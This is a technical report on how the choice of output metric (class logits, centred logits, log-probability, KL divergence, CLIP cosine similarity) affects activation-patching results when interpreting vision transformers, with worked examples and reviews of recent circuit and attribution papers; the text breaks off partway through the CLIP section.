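# Effect metrics for interpreting vision models without a token vocabulary

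## What a patching score measures and which outputs vision models offer

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one internal activation with a value from somewhere else, and records how the output changes. Most of the technique's conventions come from work on language models. A language model outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the researcher can measure how patching changes the score of the right answer. An image encoder usually outputs only vectors, long lists of numbers that describe the picture. The researcher must therefore choose how to turn those vectors into one number, and this choice affects which parts of the network look important.

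In this report, a component is the attention head, MLP layer, token position or learned feature whose effect the researcher scores. The metric $m$ is the rule that turns the model's output into a single number.

### The vision transformer

Most of these experiments use vision transformers, or ViTs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut an image into square patches and fed them to a transformer the way a language model receives words. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector for the patch's position. One extra vector, the CLS token, goes at the front of the sequence. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and the model learns to use it to summarize the whole image.

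The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (a small two-layer network). An attention block contains several heads, each of which computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that depend on the image. The MLP processes each position separately. In a GPT-style language model, a position draws only on earlier positions, whereas in a ViT every position draws on every other. Joseph notes in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that this can make it unclear which way information flows.

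What makes the architecture convenient for patching is that blocks add. Each one computes a vector and adds it to whatever its position already holds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end of the network the CLS position holds

$$x = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n,$$

where the $c_i$ are the starting embedding and everything that the heads and MLPs have added there. In ViT-Base, with 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each, that makes 144 + 12 + 1 = 157 vectors of 768 numbers, leaving aside some constant bias terms. A last normalisation step, LayerNorm, turns $x$ into the final representation $z$. Anything that sits on top of $z$, such as a classifier, also goes by the name "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.

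Many newer models also have a few positions, called registers, that match no part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had output vectors roughly ten times longer than the rest, mostly in uniform background areas. A linear classifier trained on a single outlier token identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for an ordinary patch token, so the outliers evidently held information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, which are learned tokens that the model can use to hold this information and that it discards at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they used four in all their main experiments. The exact number may not matter much, because *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that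 one constructed token reproduced most of what four trained registers contribute to the other positions in the last attention layer of a DINOv2 model (cosine similarity 0.834). *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the ViT, still includes four by default.

### Patching, ablation and the gradient shortcut

A patching experiment takes three passes. The clean run uses the original image, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a version with the relevant information removed or changed, for instance by masking the object or substituting one of another class. The third pass repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied in from the clean run. If $m$ moves back towards its clean value, the component carries some of the information that the corruption removed. Its effect is

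$$E_i = m(\text{patched}_i) - m(\text{corrupted}),$$

and the recovered fraction puts this on a common scale:

$$R_i = \frac{m(\text{patched}_i) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}.$$

Suppose the clean image shows a tabby cat, the corrupted image has a Border collie in the cat's place, and the metric $m$ is the model's tabby score minus its collie score. If $m$ is 4 on the clean image, −2 on the corrupted one, and 1 after the researcher patches a certain head, the effect is 3 and the recovered fraction is 3/6, or 0.5. These numbers are invented, but Joseph found a similar case in a ViT trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 labelled classes. Patching the output of one layer 11 head at the CLS position flipped the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Joseph lists whether that head does the same for other images as an open problem.

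The fraction usually lies between 0 and 1, but it is negative when the patch moves the score away from the clean value and exceeds 1 when the patch overshoots that value. It is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. With a clean score of 0.3 and a corrupted score of 0.1, a fluctuation of 0.1 counts as recovering half of the behaviour. Averaging the effect and the gap over many images before dividing keeps a few such cases from dominating the result.

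Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. Real models contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement on language models in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed contribution. At that rate, a head that contributes 3 units would show an effect of only about 0.9.

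Ablation needs no paired image. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other image, and records how far $m$ falls. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching with a chosen pair of inputs, because ablation disturbs everything an activation encodes, whereas patching isolates the difference between the two inputs. In the cat and collie pair, a component that only detects furry animals has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has little effect. This helps a researcher studying how the model distinguishes cats from dogs, but it hides components that matter for recognizing animals in general.

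Both recipes cost one pass per component, which adds up. ViT-Base has 144 heads and 197 positions, so scoring each head at each position takes 28,368 passes per image. Attribution patching, which Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of work on vision models, describe as a faster gradient-based alternative, estimates all of them together. The idea is a first-order Taylor expansion. With $a_i$ for the activation of component $i$,

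$$E_i \approx (a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. One clean pass, one corrupted pass and one backward pass supply every term. The estimate is good where $m$ responds to the activation in a nearly straight line and poor where it bends, so it makes sense to patch the highest-ranked components for real afterwards. The backward pass has to start from a single number that varies smoothly. Accuracy will not do, because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes which answer comes first, and its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere.

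### A linear metric is a direction

None of the three recipes fixes $m$. What the choice amounts to is easiest to see when $m$ is linear in the final representation, $m(z) = w \cdot z$ for some fixed vector $w$. Leave LayerNorm out for a moment, so that $z$ is just the sum of the $c_i$. Then

$$m(z) = w \cdot c_1 + w \cdot c_2 + \dots + w \cdot c_n.$$

Each component's term, $w \cdot c_i$, is its direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the metric by writing straight to the final representation. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing a direction $w$ and scoring each component by how far its vector points that way. For example, suppose that in two dimensions one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (1, 2). With $w$ = (1, 0) the heads score 3 and 1, but with $w$ = (0, 1) they score 0 and 2, so the ranking reverses although the network has not changed.

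LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries of $x$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, the sum no longer splits. The usual fix is to hold $\sigma$ at its value in the run under study. The rest is linear apart from a constant, so the derivation still works with an adjusted direction, obtained by multiplying $w$ entry by entry with $\gamma$, subtracting the mean of the result, and dividing by $\sigma$. From here on, $w$ stands for this adjusted direction wherever it multiplies a component's vector.

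Recomputing $\sigma$ after removing a component can give a misleading direct effect. Suppose the components add up to 12 along $w$ and $\sigma$ is 2, so $m$ is 6. One head supplies 3 of the 12. With $\sigma$ fixed, removing the head lowers $m$ to 9/2 = 4.5, a direct effect of 1.5. But if removing it also lowers $\sigma$ to 1.5, the recomputed score is 9/1.5 = 6, and the head seems to do nothing. The same rescaling can give a nonzero score to a head that writes nothing along $w$. The change in scale does happen in the real network, so it belongs in a component's total effect, which is its whole influence on the output, including through later layers, but not in a measure of what the component itself wrote.

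Ordinary patching measures total effects. If the head in the tabby example contributes 1.2 more along $w$ in the clean run than in the corrupted run, then 1.2 of its effect of 3 is direct, and the other 1.8 comes through later layers or the change of scale. When the metric uses only the CLS vector, anything a component writes at a patch position has a direct effect of exactly zero, however large its total effect, because it can reach the CLS position only through a later attention block. Registers, which the model discards at the output, have no direct effect on any metric computed from the usual outputs, yet removing them may change the result considerably. Path patching separates these routes experimentally by letting the patched activation reach only one chosen later component while everything else keeps its old input.

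The direction also matters for total effects. For a linear $m$, the total effect is $w \cdot (z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{corrupted}})$, so any change in the representation orthogonal to $w$ contributes nothing, however large. Here $w$ is the original, unadjusted vector, since $z$ has already been through LayerNorm. If $m$ is not linear, its gradient at the current $z$ replaces $w$ and varies from image to image.

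### The convention from language models

A language model ends in an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with $z$. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose correct next word is "Mary". The standard metric is the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", and its direction $w$ is the row for "Mary" minus the row for "John". "John" is the foil, the alternative with which the target is compared.

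The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises the scores of all names equally, so the metric measures only the difference between the names. It also uses logits, the scale on which the components' contributions add. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the score beforehand. Probabilities come from a softmax, an exponential rescaling of all the scores, so they flatten out near 0 and 1.

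The choice of metric can change how localized a model's fact retrieval appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) revisited an earlier claim that GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, retrieves facts while it processes the last token of the subject (the end of "The Eiffel Tower", say, in a prompt about where the tower stands). Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping in another subject, such as "The Colosseum", and patched MLP outputs in windows of five layers at every token position. They then added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times as large with probability as the metric, but only 1.22 times as large with logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle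 tokens had the larger total under logit difference.

Probability can also miss model components that push the right answer down, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary. Two attention heads in that model are known to have this effect. Patching found both when scored by logit difference but only one when scored by probability. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detecting a head was about −0.027. The missed head scored −0.022. With a harsher corruption, which reduced the probability to 0.0005, patching missed both heads under probability but still found them under logit difference.

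Logit difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. A corrupted model tends to be confident in the wrong answer, so flattening its scores lowers the foil's score, which looks like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the correct answer's score and the foil's score separately. More broadly, they recommend computing several metrics for every experiment, since each takes almost no extra compute after the forward pass, and they trust logit difference most where the metrics disagree. They also warn against accuracy and rank for exploratory work, because many components contribute a little and these metrics credit only the one that happens to cross the threshold.

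All of this evidence comes from language models, and Zhang and Nanda tested none larger than 6 billion parameters. The arguments about softmax and additive scores are mathematical, so they apply to any vision model with the same kind of output layer, but the values 4.33 and 1.22 do not carry over to other models.

### What each family of vision models outputs

The convention requires rows to subtract, and many vision models have none. Joseph calls ImageNet's 1,000 classes a makeshift dictionary and says it falls short because a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The outputs a researcher can use depend on how the model was trained.

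A supervised ViT comes closest to the language case, since its head gives one score per class. In the original design, however, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer for pre-training and a single linear layer for fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, so class scores are a linear function of $z$ only in the fine-tuned models.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image and text encoders each end in a linear projection into a shared space, where the model scales every vector to length 1 and compares images with texts by cosine similarity. The text encoder can therefore turn any sentence into a direction in that space. Scaling to length 1 is a second normalisation that the researcher has to hold fixed, for the same reason as LayerNorm.

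In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO without labels or captions by having one copy of the network match another copy's output on different crops of the same image. During training, the network produces a long vector of scores with a softmax over it, but the entries have no names, and a three-layer MLP stands between them and the features. Later uses drop that whole projection head and keep the encoder's output. DINO's successors follow the same pattern. DINOv2's training heads had 128,000 of these unnamed categories, according to Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) in *DINOv3*.

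"Features only" is not entirely accurate for the newer models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) evaluates DINOv2 with ready-made one-layer classifiers from the model's official repository. These classifiers are frozen probes, meaning they were trained on the unmodified model's features and stay fixed while the researcher intervenes on the model. After training DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues froze it and trained a text encoder to go with it. They also added two transformer layers on top of the vision model, so similarity to a text is not a linear function of DINOv3's own output.

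With these models the researcher also has to choose between the CLS vector and the patch vectors. When Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest models for longer, a linear classifier on the CLS token kept improving, while segmentation from the patch features (labelling each region of the image) got worse after about 200,000 steps. A metric built on one of these outputs is therefore poor evidence about the other.

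| Model family | What it outputs | What can serve as a metric | Where the direction $w$ comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | CLS vector, then a score for each class on a fixed list | One class score, or the difference between two | Rows of the classification head, if the head is a single linear layer |
| CLIP | Image vector in a space shared with text | Similarity to a prompt, or the difference between two prompts | Text vectors, mapped back through the image projection |
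| DINO | CLS and patch features, no named scores | Change in the features themselves, or the score of a probe | The weights of a linear probe; the model supplies none |
| DINOv2 | CLS and patch features; four registers in some versions | As for DINO, with official ImageNet classifiers available as probes | The weights of those classifiers, or of a new linear probe |
| DINOv3 | CLS and patch features; four registers | As for DINO, plus text similarity through the added layers | The weights of a linear probe; for text, only a gradient that varies by image |

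## Scoring with a classification head

A supervised ViT is the easiest case, because its classifier already gives every class on a fixed list a number. On ImageNet, a linear classifier computes 1,000 logits from the final representation,

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

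A researcher can build a metric from the logits, from the probabilities, or just from which class comes first.

### The same three heads under each metric

Suppose the image shows a Pembroke corgi. ImageNet has a separate class for the Cardigan corgi, a very similar breed, and about 120 of its 1,000 classes are dogs. The model gives Pembroke a probability of 0.6, Cardigan 0.3, the other dogs 0.09 combined, and all non-dog classes 0.01 combined.

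In this example with invented numbers, three attention heads write directly to the final representation. The dog head adds 3 to the logit of every dog class. The breed head adds 1 to Pembroke and subtracts 1 from Cardigan. The uniform head adds 4 to all 1,000 logits. The table shows how far each metric falls when the researcher removes one head and leaves the others unchanged. For KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, the table shows the rise from zero. In the table, $t$ is the target class, $f$ is the foil and $K$ is the number of classes.

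| Metric | Formula | Dog head | Breed head | Uniform head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | $\ell_t$ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Logit difference, Cardigan as foil | $\ell_t - \ell_f$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit difference, revolver as foil | $\ell_t - \ell_f$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Centred logit | $\ell_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell_k$ | 2.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability | $\log p_t$ | 0.17 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Probability | $p_t$ | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 |
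| KL divergence | $\sum_k p_k^{\text{clean}} \log (p_k^{\text{clean}} / p_k^{\text{ablated}})$ | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Prediction flip | 1 if the top class changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The uniform head ranks first under the target logit, the dog head under the centred logit and the revolver foil, and the breed head under every other metric.

### Adding a constant to every class

The uniform head scores zero in every row but the first because the softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. If a component adds $a$ to each one, then

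$$\frac{e^{\ell_t + a}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + a}} = \frac{e^a e^{\ell_t}}{e^a \sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = p_t.$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 give the same probabilities, even though the target logit is three times as large.

Real components rarely raise 1,000 logits by exactly the same amount, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the 1,000 rows. A component that writes the vector $c$ adds

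$$w_k \cdot c = (w_k - \bar w) \cdot c + \bar w \cdot c$$

to the logit of class $k$. The last term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the probabilities. The target logit includes it anyway. The centred logit subtracts it, as does any logit difference.

How much this matters depends on the size of $\bar w$, which varies between classifiers. When plain gradient descent trains a linear classifier with the usual softmax loss, the updates to the 1,000 rows sum to zero at every step, because the errors in the 1,000 probabilities sum to zero. If all the weights also start at zero, $\bar w$ stays at zero, and the target logit and the centred logit give identical effects. With a random starting point, or an optimizer such as Adam that rescales each weight's step separately, $\bar w$ is generally nonzero. Computing $\bar w$ takes one line of code, but centring is just as easy, so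 there is little reason to report the raw logit alone.

### Saturation, and what KL and flips leave out

The effect of saturation is easiest to see through the log-odds of the target,

$$s = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = \ell_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} e^{\ell_k},$$

which has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that removing a component lowers $s$ by 2. If $s$ goes from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If $s$ goes from 8 to 6, the probability drops from 0.9997 to 0.9975, which is about 200 times less. At the other end, going from −6 to −8 moves the probability only from 0.0025 to 0.0003. Zhang and Nanda ran into this lower limit in GPT-2 small, where probability hid a head that pushes the right answer down.

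Log-probability cannot exceed zero but has no lower bound. In the same three cases it falls by 1.0, 0.002 and 2.0. It therefore works well for restoring components in a corrupted run that starts with a low target probability, and badly for ablating components on an image the model classifies with near certainty.

A small change in $s$ changes the log-probability by $1 - p_t$ times as much and the probability by $p_t(1 - p_t)$ times as much. The same change therefore moves the probability about 1/250 as much for an image classified with 99.9% confidence as for one classified with 50% confidence. An average of probability effects over a set of images mostly reflects the images on which the model was unsure.

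All three metrics also have a built-in foil. The gradient of $s$ with respect to $z$ is $w_t$ minus an average of the other classes' rows, weighted by each class's share of the remaining probability. In the corgi example, Cardigan has three quarters of the probability not assigned to Pembroke, so these metrics mainly measure evidence for Pembroke over Cardigan. The dog head therefore scores only 0.17 under log-probability, even though removing it would raise the total probability of the non-dog classes from 1% to 17%.

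KL divergence needs no target class, so it works on unlabelled images. But it is never negative, so an attention head that supports the right answer can have the same score as one that suppresses it. It also shrinks small effects. If a component adds a small $\delta_k$ to the logit of each class $k$, the divergence is approximately half the variance of $\delta_k$ over the classes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Halving a small change therefore cuts its score to about a quarter.

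KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum on the clean run itself, so its gradient there is zero. Attribution patching that uses this gradient therefore estimates every component's effect as zero. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run avoids the problem.

KL divergence can make a smooth change look abrupt. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that it rose in something like a step even when the perturbation was linear and came right before the unembedding. So little of the model remains after that point that the step must come largely from the metric. Across the study's perturbations, KL rose sharply only once more than 40% of the original activation was gone. The study used a language model, but an ImageNet classifier also ends in a softmax, so its KL scores may be distorted in the same way.

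A prediction flip records only whether the top class changed. In the table, the breed head flips the prediction by moving logits a total of 2 units, while the dog head moves them 3 units and flips nothing, since the Pembroke and Cardigan logits fall together. Accuracy over thousands of images partly smooths out this threshold effect and measures something people care about, so it is a reasonable check on a finding.

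### Choosing the foil

Using Cardigan as the foil for Pembroke tests breed, while using revolver tests "dog", but also "animal", "not made of metal" and anything else that separates a corgi from a gun. Neither is the right foil in general. The meaning of a claim that a head "matters for recognizing corgis" depends on which foil was used.

In a paired design, the corrupted image usually determines the foil, so if it shows a Cardigan instead of a Pembroke, Cardigan is the natural choice. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between the two inputs for exploring, since these narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of inputs for confirming a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour). For corgis, that would mean starting with Pembroke and Cardigan pairs, then checking the result on many breeds and on images without dogs.

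Masking the object leaves no second class to use, so the researcher needs a default. One choice is the runner-up, the class that comes second on the clean image, because it was the closest competitor to the top class. The researcher should pick it on the clean run and keep it for the other runs, so that the direction $w$ stays the same. The direction still changes between images, so an average over a dataset mixes many different comparisons. Near-duplicate labels are also a problem. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and the logit difference between them probably reflects how people labelled the photographs more than it reflects vision. The two logits will often be close, which makes the recovered fraction unstable.

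Using the same foil class for every image makes results comparable across images, but the results then depend on that class's peculiarities. If the foil is revolver, an attention head that lowers the revolver score for any reason appears to support the corgi class.

The centred logit avoids relying on any single class, because it is the average of the logit differences against all the classes:

$$\ell_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\ell_t - \ell_k).$$

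Cardigan has a weight of one in a thousand in this average, the same as revolver. If a head did nothing but lower the Cardigan logit by 3, removing it would make the model call the Pembroke a Cardigan. The centred logit would change by only 0.003, but the log-odds would fall by 2.7. Centring is therefore a sensible default for finding what makes the model recognize a kind of object, but a bad one for finding what distinguishes it from the most similar classes. Averaging over the dog classes alone removes the credit for "dog" in general, but still gives Cardigan a weight of only 1 in 120.

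### Circuits scored by the centred logit

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the centred logit to score class predictions in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which studies circuits in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 with registers, and CLIP. They built the circuits from features learned by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They trained these on the residual stream at each layer and connected the features of neighbouring layers into a graph, skipping the attention blocks. They also averaged each feature over all tokens, so a circuit can show that a "green" feature mattered at some layer but not where in the image it was active.

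To score the connection from a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer, Kim and colleagues used attribution patching:

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u').$$

Here $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. From right to left, the formula multiplies how far $u$ is from this median, how strongly $d$ responds to $u$, and how strongly the centred logit $m$ responds to $d$. The procedure starts in the last layer and keeps the $k$ features with the largest effect on $m$. It then keeps the $k$ features in the layer before with the strongest connections to those, and repeats this step back to the start of the network. To explain a single feature, such as a curve detector, instead of a class prediction, Kim and colleagues replaced $m$ with that feature's activation.

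They tested the class circuits on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The main test is faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $G$ is the full graph, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. This is the recovered fraction again, applied to a whole set of components instead of one: how much of the centred logit comes back when only the circuit is intact. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit, after setting the circuit's features to their medians. A low value means that the rest of the model can't produce the class score without the circuit. Kim and colleagues report one minus completeness, so that higher is better on both tests.

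Faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose the full model has a centred logit of 10 and the empty circuit has 0. A circuit that contains the features supporting the class but leaves out those that count against it might reach 14, for a faithfulness of 1.4. If a smaller circuit reaches 6, the two average to exactly 1.0, although neither matches the model. Kim and colleagues average over circuits of different sizes (they use the area under the curve for 11 values of $k$), so they first clamp every value to the range 0 to 1, which lowers the average in this example to 0.8. Clamping stops an overshoot from making up for a shortfall, but the circuit at 14 still gets a faithfulness of 1. The unclamped values are therefore also needed to judge how closely a circuit matches the model.

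The results for faithfulness, in percent, were:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Naive feature circuit | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Selecting by connections | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Selecting by connections, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The naive circuit ranks each feature by its total effect on later features, whether or not those features are in the circuit. Selecting features by their connections instead helped a little, but most of the gain came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. Kim and colleagues did this by extending an existing method, LibraGrad, to sparse autoencoder features. As part of the extension, they stopped gradients from flowing through the autoencoder's own normalisation, for much the same reason that a direct-effect calculation holds LayerNorm's $\sigma$ fixed.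 The correction matters for attribution patching on ViTs, since uncorrected gradients picked out neurons no better than chance in the supervised ViT (23.0%, against 24.9% for random neurons).

These percentages average over circuit sizes, so 94.1% doesn't describe any particular circuit. The completeness test was nearly useless for telling methods apart, because one minus completeness was 78.1% to 90.1% even for random features and at least 94.2% for the naive feature circuits. Removing almost any substantial set of features seems to destroy the class score. Every row uses the same metric, so the gains come from a better search for circuits, and the comparison provides no evidence that the centred logit beats a foil or the log-odds.

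The paper also never states which class scores it used for DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 has no classifier of its own, so its logits presumably came from a linear classifier trained on its features. For CLIP, they could have come from a trained classifier or from similarity to the text embeddings of the class names. The recovered fraction cancels any overall difference in scale between these options, but each would have different rows $w_k$ and could therefore pick out different features. Until someone checks the code, the DINOv2 and CLIP columns are hard to reproduce or compare with the supervised ViT.

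In the supervised ViT, one example circuit, for an image of a Granny Smith apple, consists mainly of green-colour features in the early layers, round shapes by layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. One would expect this from the centred logit, since being a green, round fruit separates a Granny Smith from almost all of the other 999 classes. The round-fruit features ought to matter much less with ImageNet's "orange" class as the foil, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

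Kim and colleagues used the circuits to find shortcuts. The freight car circuit, for example, included a graffiti feature, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. They ablated one such feature for each of seven classes and measured how well the model's scores separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. This separation score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while overall accuracy went from 0.849 to 0.848. Overall accuracy could not show much of the improvement, because seven classes out of 1,000 can change it by at most 0.7 percentage points.

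### Single patches in a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, score a patch by the target class alone, with no explicit foil or centring. Their method, CAAP, maps which parts of an image support a given class. The clean run uses the real image, and the corrupted run uses a blank white image. For each patch, CAAP copies the activations of that patch and its immediate neighbours (a 3 × 3 block) from the clean run into the blank-image run, then records the final target-class score. Repeating this for every patch produces the map.

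The copying covers the first two thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in ViT-Large). Izadi and colleagues found that patch tokens attend mostly to other patches of the same object in the early and middle layers and increasingly to the background in later layers. Their maps were most accurate when the copying stopped at an intermediate layer. Copying single patches without their neighbours worked worst, while the choice of blank image (white, black, noise or the dataset's average colour) made little difference. CAAP computes all the scores in one extra pass by giving every patch its own copy of the CLS token, which can attend only to that patch's block and to the blank image elsewhere.

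Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with nine other methods on 500 images per dataset. One test deletes pixels from the image in the order the map ranks them, and another restores them to a blurred image in the same order. Both track the target-class score, and the difference between the areas under the two curves measures how well the map identifies what the model uses. They also call this faithfulness, though it is largely unrelated to Kim and colleagues' formula. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object.

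| Model | Insertion minus deletion: CAAP | Best other method | Pointing game: CAAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8% | 70.3% |

CAAP is ahead in most but not all of these comparisons. DeiT3 is another supervised ViT. The pointing-game figures may be less certain than the stated sample size suggests. Nearly all of them are exact multiples of 1/128, and their error bars fit a sample of that size, so this test probably used 128 images. If so, CAAP loses on DINOv2 by five images. The main text, like that of Kim and colleagues, doesn't specify where the class scores for DINOv2 and CLIP came from.

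It is also unclear whether the "target-class score" is a logit or a probability. The text uses "score" throughout, but the paper's overview diagram labels the output as a softmax probability. Saturation would do little harm, because all of the tests depend mainly on the order of the patches, which saturation doesn't change. But logits and probabilities can rank the patches differently, since a patch that raises all the logits equally increases the target class's logit but not its probability.

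Because CAAP inserts one block at a time, it tests whether that block is enough to raise the class score without the rest of the image. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general weakness of such tests with a component that responds only when two others are both active, so restoring either one alone does nothing. If a classifier needs to combine a corgi's ears with its short legs, the blocks containing them may both get low scores. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP doesn't fully capture interactions between patches.

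The lack of a comparison class matters most for classes with close relatives. A block of tan fur that only made dog classes in general more likely could raise the Pembroke probability from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 120, and the map would show it as evidence for a Pembroke. The same pass produces the Cardigan logit for every block, so a researcher who wants to know what identifies the breed can subtract it from the Pembroke logit without running the model again.

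## Scoring CLIP against text prompts

In CLIP, text vectors replace a classifier's rows of weights, so target scores, foils and softmax probabilities carry over from the classification head. But CLIP compares vectors of length 1, and the researcher writes the classes.

### From a prompt to a score

Write $z$ for the image vector after CLIP's projection into the shared space but before scaling. The text vector comes from the prompt's end-of-text position, and $t$ is that vector after projection and scaling to length 1. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

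$$\cos(z,t) = \frac{z \cdot t}{|z|}.$$

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax to give confident probabilities. CLIP therefore multiplies them by a number $s$, which it learns along with the weights. The temperature is $\tau = 1/s$, although many people call $s$ the temperature. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 ($s \approx 14$) and capped $s$ at 100 because training was unstable without a cap. Each trained model stores its own value of $s$, so there is no need to assume 100.

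To build a zero-shot classifier, the researcher writes one prompt per class, encodes them all once, and applies a softmax to the scaled cosines:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s \cos(z,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s \cos(z,t_j)}}.$$

As Radford and colleagues note, this is an ordinary linear classifier with inputs and weights of length 1 and no constant term. Their best model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on any of ImageNet's labels.

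Suppose, using invented numbers and a multiplier of 100, that an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a tabby cat" and 0.25 to "a photo of a Border collie". The logit gap is 3, and a softmax over the two prompts gives the cat a probability of 0.95. Ablating a head changes the similarities to 0.265 and 0.255, which reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 0.73. With a multiplier of 14.3, the same similarities would give probabilities of 0.61 before the ablation and 0.54 after it, so the effect would look much weaker.

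The multiplier never changes which prompt scores highest, so it has no effect on accuracy. It also cancels out of the recovered fraction when the metric is a difference of cosines. Probabilities and log-probabilities depend on it, so effects on them aren't comparable between two CLIP models with different multipliers.

### How the length of the image vector changes the score

Suppose a component adds a small vector $\delta$ to $z$. The top of the fraction, $z \cdot t$, grows by $\delta \cdot t$. The length $|z|$ grows by about $\delta \cdot z / |z|$, which is the part of $\delta$ that points along $z$. The quotient rule then gives, to first order,

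$$\Delta \cos \approx \frac{1}{|z|}\left(\delta \cdot t - \cos(z,t)\,\frac{\delta \cdot z}{|z|}\right).$$

The first term is how much the component writes in the prompt's direction. The second is a penalty for making $z$ longer. If $\delta$ points exactly along $z$, the two cancel, because scaling a vector doesn't change its direction. But a component that lengthens $z$ without writing anything in the prompt's direction lowers the similarity.

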